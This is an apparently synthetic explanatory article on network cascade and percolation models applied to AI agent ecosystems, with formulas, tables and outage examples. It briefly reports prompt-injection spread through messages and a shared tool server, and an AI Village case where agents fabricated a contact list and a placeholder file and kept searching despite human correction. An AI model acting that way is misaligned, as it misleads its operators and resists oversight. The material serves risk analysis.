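# Network models of cascades and systemic risk, applied to populations of AI agents

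## How failures can pass between AI agents

Network science studies systems with many connected parts, such as power grids, banking systems and groups of friends. One branch studies cascades, in which problems in one part cause problems in others, and systemic risk, the danger that a whole system fails. Most of its models predate today's AI, but researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat.

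Suppose a food wholesaler runs an agent that reads notices from manufacturers. The agent misreads one and writes in the company's stock file that a manufacturer has recalled a brand of baby formula, when the recall was for a different brand. A purchasing agent reads the file and cancels the next delivery. A customer-service agent reads it too and messages two hundred shops. Some of the shops have their own agents, which take the product off sale. Parents' shopping agents turn to the one other brand in stock, whose ordering site slows and then stops under the extra traffic. Only the first agent made a mistake, and the others did roughly what their owners wanted, given the information they had.

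### Nodes, links and cascades

A node is a part that can fail, such as an agent, a model, a tool, a company or a bank. In the formula case, the nodes include the agent that read the notice, the stock file, the shops' agents and the ordering site. A link is a route by which failure can pass from one node to another. Physicists call nodes and links "sites" and "bonds", and sociologists call them "actors" and "ties", according to Newman's *The structure and function of complex networks*.

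Each link here points in the direction a failure travels, from supplier to dependent or from debtor to creditor. If a shop's agent relies on the wholesaler's messages, the arrow runs from the wholesaler to the shop. Software engineers often draw arrows the other way, from a program to the things it needs, so the arrows in a borrowed diagram may need to be reversed. Two agents that message each other have two links, one in each direction.

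The degree of a node is the number of links it has. When links have a direction, a node has an in-degree, the number of nodes whose failure could directly affect it, and an out-degree, the number of nodes that its own failure could directly affect. A hub is a node whose degree is far above average. A language model with a hundred thousand agents running on it has a very high out-degree, even if it depends on only a few suppliers.

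A node's failure could spread to any node that can be reached by following the arrows out from it. Newman calls this set the node's out-component. A cascade is the set of nodes that actually fail, or adopt a behaviour, as a result of one initial event passing along links. It can be much smaller than the out-component because links do not always pass the effect on. The purchasing agent, for example, might have checked the notice for itself. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" more loosely, for any build-up of effects through connected components, including cases where no component has failed.

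A giant component is a connected group that contains a fixed fraction of all nodes however large the network grows. Suppose the largest connected group in a network of a thousand nodes has 300 members, and the network grows to a million nodes with the same pattern of linking. If the largest group now has about 300,000 members, it is a giant component. If it still has only a few hundred, the network has no giant component, and no single failure can travel far. In the random networks that Newman reviews, a giant component appears at a definite point as links become more plentiful.

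### What connects one agent to another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, so links include much more than conversation.

The most obvious way for a failure to pass between agents is through messages. A message usually carries a claim, true or false, which may lose accuracy as it is passed on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model was tested on ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A current model would probably lose less at each step, but the experiment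 shows how an error can grow along a chain even when no single step looks like a breakdown. Messages can also carry instructions, including planted ones that tell the receiving agent to pass them on. They can spread behaviour too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents' choices of songs drifted away from the songs' own appeal when the agents were shown how often others had recommended each one.

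When one agent delegates a task to another, its message carries added authority. A distorted goal can pass down to the second agent and bad work can pass back up, so delegation puts two arrows on the diagram. Reid and colleagues give the example of an office chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without saying where the traveller starts from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Later agents do not reliably correct such errors. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, Barrak examined a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

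Agents that share files or memory can mislead one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Drawing such a file as a separate node, with arrows in from the agents that write to it and arrows out to the agents that read it, is useful because the file can still spread the error after the agent that made it has been corrected.

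Shared tools and services can spread outages and tampered results between agents. If a team of agents shares one daily credit allowance for an online service, the heavy users can exhaust it and stall the whole team, including agents that used little of it. Reid and colleagues also describe a hypothetical tool server used by agents at many organisations. An attacker slips an instruction into one tool's output, and within hours the instruction is running inside dozens of organisations. These organisations do no business with each other, so a map of who talks to whom would show no path between them.

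Agents can also fail together because they share an underlying model. An outage at the provider stops every agent that runs on that model, and a blind spot in the model appears in all of them. Using different models removes only part of the problem. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

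### Four ways a failure spreads

A diagram of nodes and links does not settle how far a failure will go. That also depends on what it takes to bring a node down, and the models in later sections fall into four groups by their answer:

- Each link has its own independent chance of passing the failure on, so one contact can be enough. A planted instruction that agents obey one time in ten would spread like this. The usual name is simple contagion.
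- A node changes only after several of its contacts have changed. An agent might ignore a wrong answer from one other agent and adopt it when four agents give it. This is complex contagion, and the number or fraction of contacts required is the node's threshold.
- A failed node's work moves to the nodes that remain, and some of them fail under the extra load, as the second brand's ordering site did.
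- A failed node owes something that it can no longer pay. When a bank defaults, its creditors take a loss, and a creditor fails in its turn if the loss exceeds its buffer, meaning the amount it can lose before failing.

Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009), in *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks*, put models of all these kinds into one scheme. In its basic form, every node has a fragility φ that changes over time and a fixed threshold θ. A node fails once φ reaches θ. Each failure raises the fragility of neighbouring nodes, and the calculation repeats until no more nodes fail. They measure systemic risk as the fraction of nodes that have failed by then. For simple contagion, they extend the scheme to make failure probabilistic.

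The models differ mostly in their rule for raising φ, and the choice of rule can reverse the result. Lorenz and colleagues made the best-connected node of one small network fail under two different rules. When a node's fragility was the fraction of its neighbours that had failed, the whole network failed. When the failing node instead divided a fixed load equally among its neighbours, each received a small share and no other node failed. A map of an agent population is therefore not enough to tell whether its hubs are dangerous, because that depends on what passes along the links.

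The scheme also shows that two of the four groups are more similar than they appear. Lorenz and colleagues found that an existing model of bankruptcies among firms tied by credit and supply was mathematically the same as a well-known model of people who join a riot once enough others have. Treating debt separately is still useful in practice, because an analyst can estimate a bank's threshold from its accounts, whereas an agent's threshold has to be measured in experiments.

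A common shock differs from all four because it hits many nodes at once through a shared dependency, and no node passes it to another. If a provider ships a faulty update to a model, ten thousand agents can go wrong in the same minute even if none of them has any contact with the others. In a network diagram, the model would be a hub with an arrow to each agent, so cutting the links among the agents would not help. Recent work on AI in finance distinguishes common shocks from contagion. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) lists contagion through debts between banks separately from similar holdings that expose many institutions to one shock. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) uses a network model for contagion between agents, and holds that the design of the network can limit this contagion but cannot reduce total risk below the minimum set by a common exposure.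 Lowering that minimum requires preventing the fault or severing the exposure.

### Why researchers apply these models to AI

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system. Soon after the 2008 financial crisis, Lorenz and colleagues observed that economists were only then beginning to accept that a system can be unsound even when each institution in it is sound.

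Hammond and colleagues similarly expect the surrounding networks to change in three ways as AI agents take over roles from people. The networks may grow larger, because software is easy to copy. Interactions may become faster. Connections may become denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of counterpart than a specialised program can. They worry about errors passing along chains of delegation, and also about rewiring, meaning changes in who deals with whom. Agents may come to prefer dealing with other agents over people, because agents respond faster or cost less, and some agents could become more central in the network than anyone intended.

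Hammond and colleagues' point about shared models is the most relevant to network structure. Only well-resourced companies can afford to train the strongest models, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of them, and those few models will be nodes with far more links than the rest. Newman wrote that in most networks of a million nodes, removing any one has little effect. An agent ecosystem (a population of deployed agents together with the models, tools, services and people they depend on) may well be an exception. However, Hammond and colleagues argued largely from trends, and they acknowledged in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare.

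An AI system can also work as intended when evaluators test it alone and still contribute to harm across a network. Neumann and Singh illustrate this with a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second, from an outside supplier, classifies the case as a crisis, and a third writes a crisis response. A passing complaint becomes a formal report, though no component has obviously malfunctioned. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on physical infrastructure, where a power cut can take down the internet and so cause further power cuts. It concludes that an AI system's risk depends heavily on how connected it is to other systems, and that a system in a closed setting probably poses less risk.

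Reid and colleagues offer a more recent framework based on who governs the links between agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can log each handoff and return the system to an earlier state. Where several organisations share a marketplace under common rules, each can fully see only its own side. On the open internet nobody is in charge, and Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt a failure spreading through shared infrastructure. An equivalent of the trading halts used by stock exchanges would have to work across many platforms at once, and no standards body has yet brought the operators together to build one.

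They also consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations seldom linked agents to one another by design. Coding tools that start worker agents were an exception, and assistants belonging to different employees sometimes came into contact through shared documents, calendars or code. If those firms are typical, failures in business use would currently spread mostly through shared files, tools and models, and a study that mapped only the messages between agents would miss these routes.

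## Percolation: when a fault that crosses single links spreads widely

Simple contagion is the easiest of the four kinds of spread to calculate. Let q be the probability that a failed node passes the failure across any one of its links. Physicists use percolation theory for problems of this kind, such as the movement of fluids through porous rock and the spread of forest fires.

We can model a cascade by deciding in advance which links would transmit the fault. We keep each link with probability q and delete the rest. The cascade from any starting node is then whatever that node can still reach. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002) applied this idea to diseases that people catch once and then recover from or die of. The outbreak was everyone connected to the first case through contacts that would transmit the disease. The timing of transmission didn't affect the outbreak's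 final size, so an agent that passes on an error after a week counts the same as one that does so after a second.

A failure can therefore spread widely only if the surviving links form a giant component. The percolation threshold is the value of q at which a giant component first appears. The calculation is simplest for two-way links, such as those between agents that message each other, so this section covers one-way links last.

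### The branching ratio

Most of the theory uses the configuration model, a random network in which the degree of every node is fixed. Each node starts with as many loose link-ends as its degree, and the ends are then joined in random pairs until none are left.

In such a network, a failure that travels along a link tends to arrive at a node with more links than average. A node of degree 20 has twenty ends at which the failure could arrive and a node of degree 2 has only two, so the failure is ten times as likely to reach the node of degree 20. If p_k is the fraction of nodes with degree k, and angle brackets mean an average over all nodes, then the node at the end of a link has degree k with probability k·p_k/⟨k⟩. The failure came in by one of its links, which leaves k − 1 to go out by. The average of k − 1 under these probabilities is the mean excess degree:

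κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

Each onward link passes the failure with probability q, so a node that failed through a link brings down, on average,

R = qκ

further nodes. This is the branching ratio. When R is below one, each generation of failures is smaller on average than the last and the cascade dies out. When R is above one, the generations tend to grow until the failure starts running out of fresh nodes. The two cases meet at q = 1/κ, which is the percolation threshold.

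Molloy and Reed (1995), in *A Critical Point for Random Graphs with a Given Degree Sequence*, proved the threshold for the case in which every link passes the failure. They explored a component outward from one node. Each newly found node of degree k uses up one unexplored link and adds k − 1 new ones, so the number of unexplored links changes by k − 2. A giant component therefore exists if the sum of k(k − 2)p_k over all degrees is positive, which is equivalent to κ > 1. Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (2001), reached the same condition by a different method and showed that the average number of nodes grows by a factor of κ with each further step from the starting node. Fountoulakis, in *Percolation on Sparse Random Graphs with Given Degree Sequence*, later proved the threshold for links that pass the failure only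 some of the time.

The formula requires only a list of degrees, so Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, could calculate thresholds for code repositories from their development records.

### Two networks with the same number of links

The mean excess degree, κ, also equals the mean degree minus one, plus the variance of the degrees divided by their mean. More uneven degrees therefore raise κ even when the total number of links stays the same.

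In a large, uneven network where 90% of nodes have degree 2 and 10% are hubs with degree 20, the mean degree is 3.8. The average squared degree is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 400 = 43.6, so κ = (43.6 − 3.8)/3.8, or about 10.5, and the threshold, 1/κ, is about 9.5%. The hubs hold 53% of the link-ends, so a failure that crosses a link reaches a hub about 53% of the time.

In the Poisson network, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link, so the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This variance adds one to κ, which cancels the "minus one" in the formula, so κ is 3.8 and the threshold is about 26%.

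The same reasoning gives the expected size of a cascade below the threshold. The starting node is an ordinary node with ⟨k⟩ links on average, so it brings down q⟨k⟩ others. Each later generation is R times the size of the one before, and the total is

1 + q⟨k⟩(1 + R + R² + …) = 1 + q⟨k⟩ / (1 − qκ)

| Crossing probability q | R, uneven network | Expected cascade, uneven network | R, Poisson network | Expected cascade, Poisson network |
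|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 | 1.4 nodes | 0.19 | 1.2 nodes |
| 9% | 0.94 | 7 nodes | 0.34 | 1.5 nodes |
| 9.5% | 0.995 | 73 nodes | 0.36 | 1.6 nodes |
| 15% | 1.57 | above threshold | 0.57 | 2.3 nodes |
| 25% | 2.62 | above threshold | 0.95 | 20 nodes |

In the uneven network, raising q from 9% to 9.5% multiplies the expected cascade size by ten. At 9.5%, each generation is nearly as large as the one before, so the chain dies out slowly and many generations add to the total. The series in the brackets sums to 10 at R = 0.9 and to 100 at R = 0.99.

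Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Even at q = 9.5%, most cascades in the uneven network stop after a node or two, and a few very large ones account for most of the average. Newman, Strogatz and Watts found that at the threshold, for almost any degree distribution, the probability of a cascade of exactly s nodes falls off roughly as s to the power −3/2 for large s. The probability of a cascade reaching at least a given large size therefore falls only about tenfold when that size increases a hundredfold. A company that had seen only small incidents could not safely conclude that its agents were far below the threshold.

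Above the threshold, large cascades are possible but not certain. By Newman's equations for this region, a failure at a random node in the uneven network has about a 17% chance of setting off a large cascade when q = 15%. Such a cascade would reach about 17% of all nodes, including 69% of the hubs but only 11% of the nodes of degree 2. In the Poisson network, cascades average just over two nodes at the same crossing probability.

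Newman also tested how far ignoring the network's structure shifts the estimated threshold. For networks whose degrees followed a power law with a cutoff, his formula gave a threshold of 0.329, and simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes gave about 0.32. A standard epidemic model, in which each case infects the same average number of people but picks them at random from the whole population, gave 0.558. An analyst using that model would have wrongly judged crossing probabilities of 40% or 50% to be safe.

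### Networks in which the threshold vanishes

In some networks the degrees are so uneven that the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows. This happens when the fraction of nodes with degree k falls off as a power law, k^(−α), with α between 2 and 3. As such a network grows, its mean degree levels off, but its largest hubs keep getting larger, and their squared degrees make ⟨k²⟩ grow without limit. This makes κ grow without limit too, so the threshold, 1/κ, tends to zero. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), used this kind of argument to show that random breakdowns of nodes would not split an idealised Internet into small pieces.

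Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), found the same effect while trying to explain computer viruses. Records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 showed typical lifetimes of six to fourteen months, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Yet each virus infected only a tiny share of computers. Standard models could produce both long lifetimes and low infection levels only if every virus happened to spread at a rate just above the epidemic threshold. In a network with power-law degrees there was no threshold, so a slow-spreading virus could persist at a very low level.

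In their model, unlike in percolation, a cured computer can catch the virus again, but in both the threshold vanishes because ⟨k²⟩ is unbounded. A vanishing threshold need not mean a large outbreak. By their approximate formula for a network with a mean degree of 6, a spreading rate of 0.1 keeps about 7% of computers infected, and a rate of 0.05 keeps only about 0.25% infected.

Real networks are finite, so their largest hub has a finite degree and their threshold is above zero, though it can still be very low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), calculated that with an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 nodes, the threshold is close to ten times lower than in a network with the same mean degree but evenly spread links. With that exponent, increasing the number of nodes a thousandfold lowers the threshold by another factor of ten. An agent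 ecosystem that grew in this way could cross its threshold even if no agent became less careful.

The formula becomes unreliable when a single node supplies most of κ. Adding one node with 200 links to a Poisson network of 1,000 nodes with mean degree 3.8 raises κ to about 13.6 and lowers the threshold to 7.4%. According to the formula, a failure with q = 10% should then sustain itself. But the hub can fail only once. It would bring down about 20 neighbours, which would bring down perhaps a dozen more nodes, and the cascade would then die out among nodes of ordinary degree. Sustained branching requires enough hubs for the failure to keep reaching new ones. Many agent ecosystems may have only a handful of very large hubs, so this limitation matters more for them than for the large social networks that the theory often describes.

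### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that links join nodes at random once the degrees are fixed, that the network has few short loops, and that each link gets one independent chance to transmit the fault.

Short loops make some of a failure's routes redundant. If three agents all read one another's messages, the third may already have an error from the first when the second passes it on. Such loops are rare in a large configuration model with moderate degrees, because the chance that two neighbours of a node are also linked to each other shrinks as the network grows. They are more common in teams of agents, whose members often all share the same files. In an extreme case, where a company runs thousands of tightly linked teams with no links between teams, the formula could give a branching ratio well above one even though no failure could spread beyond the team where it began.

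A node's links do not transmit independently when some nodes are more infectious than others. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that percolation models with independent links that use the average crossing probability still give the correct threshold, average cascade size below it and final size of a large cascade. They do not give the correct chance of a large cascade or distribution of cascade sizes, so Newman's claim that only the average crossing probability mattered was only partly right. Suppose that every agent has two contacts, and that half of all agents forward a planted instruction to both while the other half forward it to neither. The average crossing probability is 50%, so percolation with independent links gives a 25% chance that a cascade stops at the first agent, when the true chance is 50%. This problem seems likely to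 be common among AI agents, because an instruction that takes over an agent probably affects everything the agent sends.

Hubs may also be less infectious per link than other nodes. Newman found that if a node's chance of passing on a disease across each link is inversely proportional to its degree, no epidemic is possible, however uneven the degrees are. An agent that deals with only a few of its contacts before someone corrects it might come close to this case, but an agent that broadcasts the same message to every contact does not fit it.

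### Estimates from the actual links

An analyst with a map of the real links does not need to assume random wiring. One approach uses the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever a link joins two nodes. Squaring the matrix counts the two-step routes between nodes, and cubing it counts the three-step routes. For long routes, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by about λ, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This suggests a threshold of 1/λ for the probability that a fault crosses a link.

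However, λ also counts routes that cross a link and come straight back, which don't spread a failure because the node they return to has already failed. The non-backtracking matrix leaves these routes out. It has a row and a column for each direction of each link, and a 1 wherever a failure could cross one link and then the other without turning back. *Percolation on sparse networks* (Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová, 2014) showed that in a large, sparse network with few short loops, the threshold is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. If every node has three links and the wiring is otherwise random, the adjacency matrix gives a threshold of 1/3, while the non-backtracking matrix gives the correct value of 1/2.

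Karrer and colleagues proved that, even in a network with short loops, the non-backtracking estimate is never above the true threshold, so any error makes the network look more vulnerable than it is. The estimate does not apply to a network with no loops at all. Their companion method for calculating cascade sizes also agreed closely with simulations on two networks that contain loops, a map of the Internet with 22,963 nodes and a file-sharing network with 62,586.

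The estimate can be too cautious. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2020), in *The localization of non-backtracking centrality in networks and its physical consequences*, found that in many real networks the largest eigenvalue reflects one small part of the network. A failure may multiply inside a dense cluster and go no further, so the estimate gives the point at which that cluster is in danger, not the whole network. *Percolation and localisation* (2025) proposes using the eigenvalues below the largest one in such cases. Correcting for loops directly has had mixed results. *Beyond the locally tree-like approximation for percolation on real networks* (2016) reports that, in tests on 98 real networks, discounting triangles clearly improved predictions for failing nodes but did much less for failing links. *Ensemble-level loopy message passing with generalized-edge closure for percolation* (2026)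 presents a method that gives better threshold estimates for highly clustered networks.

*Percolation on dense graph sequences*, by Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues, showed that the adjacency matrix gives the right threshold, 1/λ, for dense networks, in which a fixed share of all possible links is present. In August 2026, *The critical probability for percolation on finite graphs*, by Christoph, Morawski and Wigderson, proved a version for essentially any finite network. This does not contradict Karrer and colleagues, because the new result uses a weaker meaning of "large". Above 1/λ, a connected group whose size is about some fixed multiple of λ is likely to appear. In a network of a million agents with λ = 50, that might be a few dozen agents. For the isolated teams described above, the result indicates when a failure could take over a team.

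### One-way links

Many links in an agent ecosystem run only one way. An agent depends on its language model, for example, but the model does not usually depend on the agent. A failure that reaches a node through one of its j incoming links can leave through any of its k outgoing links. *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks* (Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues, 2002) shows that the mean number of onward links is then ⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩, so the threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨jk⟩.

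When links are directed, high degrees lower the threshold only if the same nodes have many links in both directions. If in-degree and out-degree are unrelated, the mean number of onward links is ⟨k⟩, however large the hubs are. Schwartz and colleagues checked this against the University of Notre Dame's website, where pages had an average of about 4.6 links in each direction. If the degrees had been unrelated, ⟨jk⟩ would have been about 21 and the threshold about 22%. The measured ⟨jk⟩ was about 200, which puts the threshold near 2%.

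The matrix method is simpler when links run one way. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2007), in *Weighted percolation on directed networks*, argued that if a network has few short loops, the threshold is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary adjacency matrix, because a failure cannot travel back along a one-way link. Boguñá and Serrano, in *Generalized percolation in random directed networks*, provide a more general theory for networks that mix one-way and two-way links, as agent ecosystems do.

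The chance of a large cascade and its size were both 17% in the uneven network at q = 15%, but they can differ when links are one-way. Kenah and Robins explain that, in that case, the chance depends on how many nodes have a route into the giant component, and the size depends on how many nodes can be reached from it. A population with a few widely read sources and many passive readers could therefore have rare but large cascades.

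Link direction can matter a lot, as with a language model that has three suppliers and serves 100,000 agents. If an analyst treated its links as two-way, its squared degree would add about ten billion to the sum used to calculate κ, and the estimated threshold would be close to zero. In the directed formula, the model adds only 3 × 100,000, or 300,000. If the agents cannot affect the model or its suppliers, a failure that starts with an agent cannot spread through the model to other agents. A fault that starts in the model is a common shock, and the percolation threshold does not determine how many agents it hits directly.

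## Loss of hubs and overload of what remains

In a model of spreading faults, any link can transmit a failure. Nodes also depend on links for data, messages and electricity, so losing one node can disable others that never received anything faulty. For example, a purchasing agent that cannot reach any supplier cannot do its job, even if its own software works.

Network scientists call a network "robust yet fragile" if it stays connected when nodes fail at random but breaks up when it loses its hubs. Economists instead use the phrase for a financial system that absorbs small shocks but fails under large ones.

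### Random failure and the loss of hubs

The best-known experiment is by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a power-law degree distribution, with a few very large hubs. They then removed nodes, at random or in order of degree, highest first, and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes.

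In the uneven network, removing 5% of nodes at random left the average route length unchanged, because most nodes have only a few links and few routes pass through them. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average route length. The network broke into small pieces once about 18% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the most connected, whereas random removal shrank it slowly, one node at a time.

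They found the same pattern in real networks. Their map of the Internet had 6,209 nodes, each an independently run network such as an internet provider. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average route length, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it, and the map fell apart when about 3% of the most connected nodes were gone. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart when the most connected 6.7% were removed. However, *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) cites a conflicting analysis, in which the web could stay well connected after losing every page with five or more links.

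Percolation theory explains why removing hubs does more damage than removing nodes at random. If each node survives with probability p, a giant component exists only if pκ is above one, which is the threshold for spreading faults with p in place of q. The network can therefore lose up to 1 − 1/κ of its nodes at random and keep a giant component. Cohen and colleagues applied this result to random breakdowns of the Internet. *Network Robustness and Fragility* (Callaway, Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2000) extended the theory to removals that depend on degree. Hubs contribute most of κ, so removing them lowers it quickly.

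The effect is large in the two example networks with a mean degree of 3.8, for which κ was about 10.5 and 3.8:

| Network | Share of nodes lost at random before it breaks up | Share lost when the highest degrees go first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of nodes with degree 2, 10% with degree 20 | 90% | 9.5% |
| Poisson degrees | 74% | 34% |

A high κ thus keeps the uneven network connected through almost any accident, but it also lets a fault spread through that network at a crossing probability of only 9.5%.

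Albert and colleagues reported that their even network fell apart once about 28% of its nodes had been removed, whether at random or by degree. By the same theory, a network with Poisson degrees and a mean of four should break up under random removal only when 75% of nodes are gone and the mean degree has fallen to one. Under removal by degree, it should break up at about 36%. The reported figure for random removal therefore appears to be a mistake, and networks with even degrees tolerate accidents much better than the experiment suggested. Uneven networks are still clearly vulnerable to the loss of their hubs.

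### What a list of degrees leaves out

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues objected in *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet* (2005) that two networks can have the same degrees but very different weak points. A router can handle only so much traffic in total, so engineers can give it a few fast connections or many slow ones. Routers in the middle of the Internet have a few fast connections. The routers with the most connections sit at the edge, where they gather traffic from many homes and offices. Destroying one of these cuts off its local customers but leaves everyone else connected. Albert and colleagues used a map of links between whole networks, which could not show where the busiest routers were.

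Doyle and colleagues argued that the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, which route traffic around a router that stops working but offer much less protection against one that keeps working and sends out false information.

This fits a broader idea from Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), that designing a system to cope with frequent disturbances can leave it exposed to rare ones. In their example, a forester plants trees on a grid and leaves some strips bare as firebreaks. Each bare strip reduces the timber yield, so the forester puts most of them where sparks usually land. Ordinary fires then stay small, and the forest yields far more timber than a randomly planted one. But a spark where sparks almost never land can burn a huge area, because hardly any firebreaks protect it. To find such a weakness, an engineer would need to know what the designers had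 planned for, and a list of node degrees doesn't include that information.

Degrees can be just as misleading in an agent ecosystem. Suppose 50,000 agents use a tool that adds optional calendar reminders. Only three gateways use a login service, but every agent's requests pass through one of those gateways. The login service has a degree of three, yet its failure stops every agent. The size of the giant component is an imperfect measure of damage here too, because an agent that has lost its language model cannot work even if it can still reach many other agents.

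### Overload, step by step

Removing a node can also put more work on those that remain. Motter and Lai gave a simple model of this:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. A node's load, L, is the number of these routes that pass through it.
2. Each node has a capacity of (1 + α) × L. The buffer, α, is the same for every node, so α = 0.2 means that each node can carry 20% more than its normal load.
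3. One node fails. Traffic that used to pass through it takes the next shortest route, which raises the load on some nodes.
4. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well. The routes change again, and the process repeats until no node has too much to carry.

A little-used backup is especially prone to overload in this model. Suppose one gateway normally carries 100 routes and a slower one carries 20. If the first fails, the second must carry all 120, six times its usual load, so it survives only if α is at least 5.

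Motter and Lai tested the model on networks of about 5,000 nodes with power-law degrees. Random failures did little harm on average. With α = 0.2, removing the single node with the highest load disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry double its normal load, the largest connected group shrank by over 20%. A network in which every node had three links suffered no cascades, even with α = 0.05. At the same α, removing one well-chosen node cut a comparable network with uneven degrees to less than a tenth of its size.

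Nodes in the power grid of the western United States have fairly similar degrees, which would not have predicted a large cascade, but their loads vary much more. Removing one heavily loaded node reduced the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even with α = 1. Removing a node with many links, or one chosen at random, did not set off a large cascade.

Damage can appear far from the node that failed. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example of a strongly nonlocal cascade in a version of the model where links overload. An operator who checked only the neighbours of the broken link would have missed it.

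AI providers have reported failures that follow these steps closely. According to OpenAI, in February 2026 a cloud provider took one of the database copies that ChatGPT used to check who was logged in offline for routine maintenance. Its traffic moved to the other copies, which slowed down and began to refuse requests. If five copies share traffic equally, losing one increases the load on each of the rest by 25%, and losing a second raises it to 67% above normal.

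Some of OpenAI's software then made matters worse by resending failed requests. Motter and Lai's model has no such effect, because total demand in it never rises. Retries can raise demand considerably. If each attempt has a 50% chance of failing and programs retry up to twice, each original request produces 1.75 attempts on average. OpenAI described a similar failure in April 2026, when a brief disruption exposed a login system with too little spare capacity and automatic retries added to the overload.

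Overload can also start without the loss of any node. On July 14, 2026, a change to traffic routing at OpenAI sent too many requests to a small part of the available capacity, and some users could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. On June 2, a faulty configuration made one internal service repeatedly open connections to a system that several products shared. According to OpenAI, this slowed its API, prevented some ChatGPT users from logging in, and caused the coding tool Codex to wrongly turn users away for making too many requests. Codex did this because it depended on a separate service to enforce usage limits, and that service had become unhealthy.

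### Networks that need each other

Power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) illustrates how the loss of one station can shut down some of these computers, which shuts down more stations, until the blackout covers over half of the system.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of two networks, A and B, of equal size. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the giant component of its own network.

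If some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B stop working, and so do any nodes in A that have lost contact with A's giant component. The partners of those cut-off nodes stop too. These losses cut off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then stop. The failures pass back and forth until the nodes still working in A are the partners of those still working in B, or none are left.

A single network with Poisson degrees has a giant component as long as its mean degree is above one. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a pair of such networks needs a mean degree of at least 2.4554. If both networks have a mean degree of four, their equations imply that an initial loss of 38% of nodes leaves about 37% working, while a loss of 39% leaves none. A single network of the same kind would still have about 54% of its nodes connected after a 39% loss.

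The reason for this sudden collapse is visible in the equations. Let M be the fraction of all nodes that end up working, p the fraction that survive the first failure, and c the mean degree. For one network,

M = p(1 − e^(−cM))

and for the pair,

M = p(1 − e^(−cM))²

The square appears because a node must be connected in both networks. When M is small, the expression in brackets is close to cM. For one network, the right-hand side is about pcM, which shrinks in proportion to M. A very small working part can therefore sustain itself once pc is slightly above one, and as p falls the working part shrinks gradually to nothing. For the pair, the right-hand side is about pc²M², which is far less than M when M is small enough. A small working part therefore always shrinks to nothing, so the working part is either large or absent.

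Buldyrev and colleagues also found that the number of stages in a cascade grows without limit as the initial loss approaches the critical value. Losses can become small for many stages before they increase again, so an operator might think the system was stabilising when it was about to collapse.

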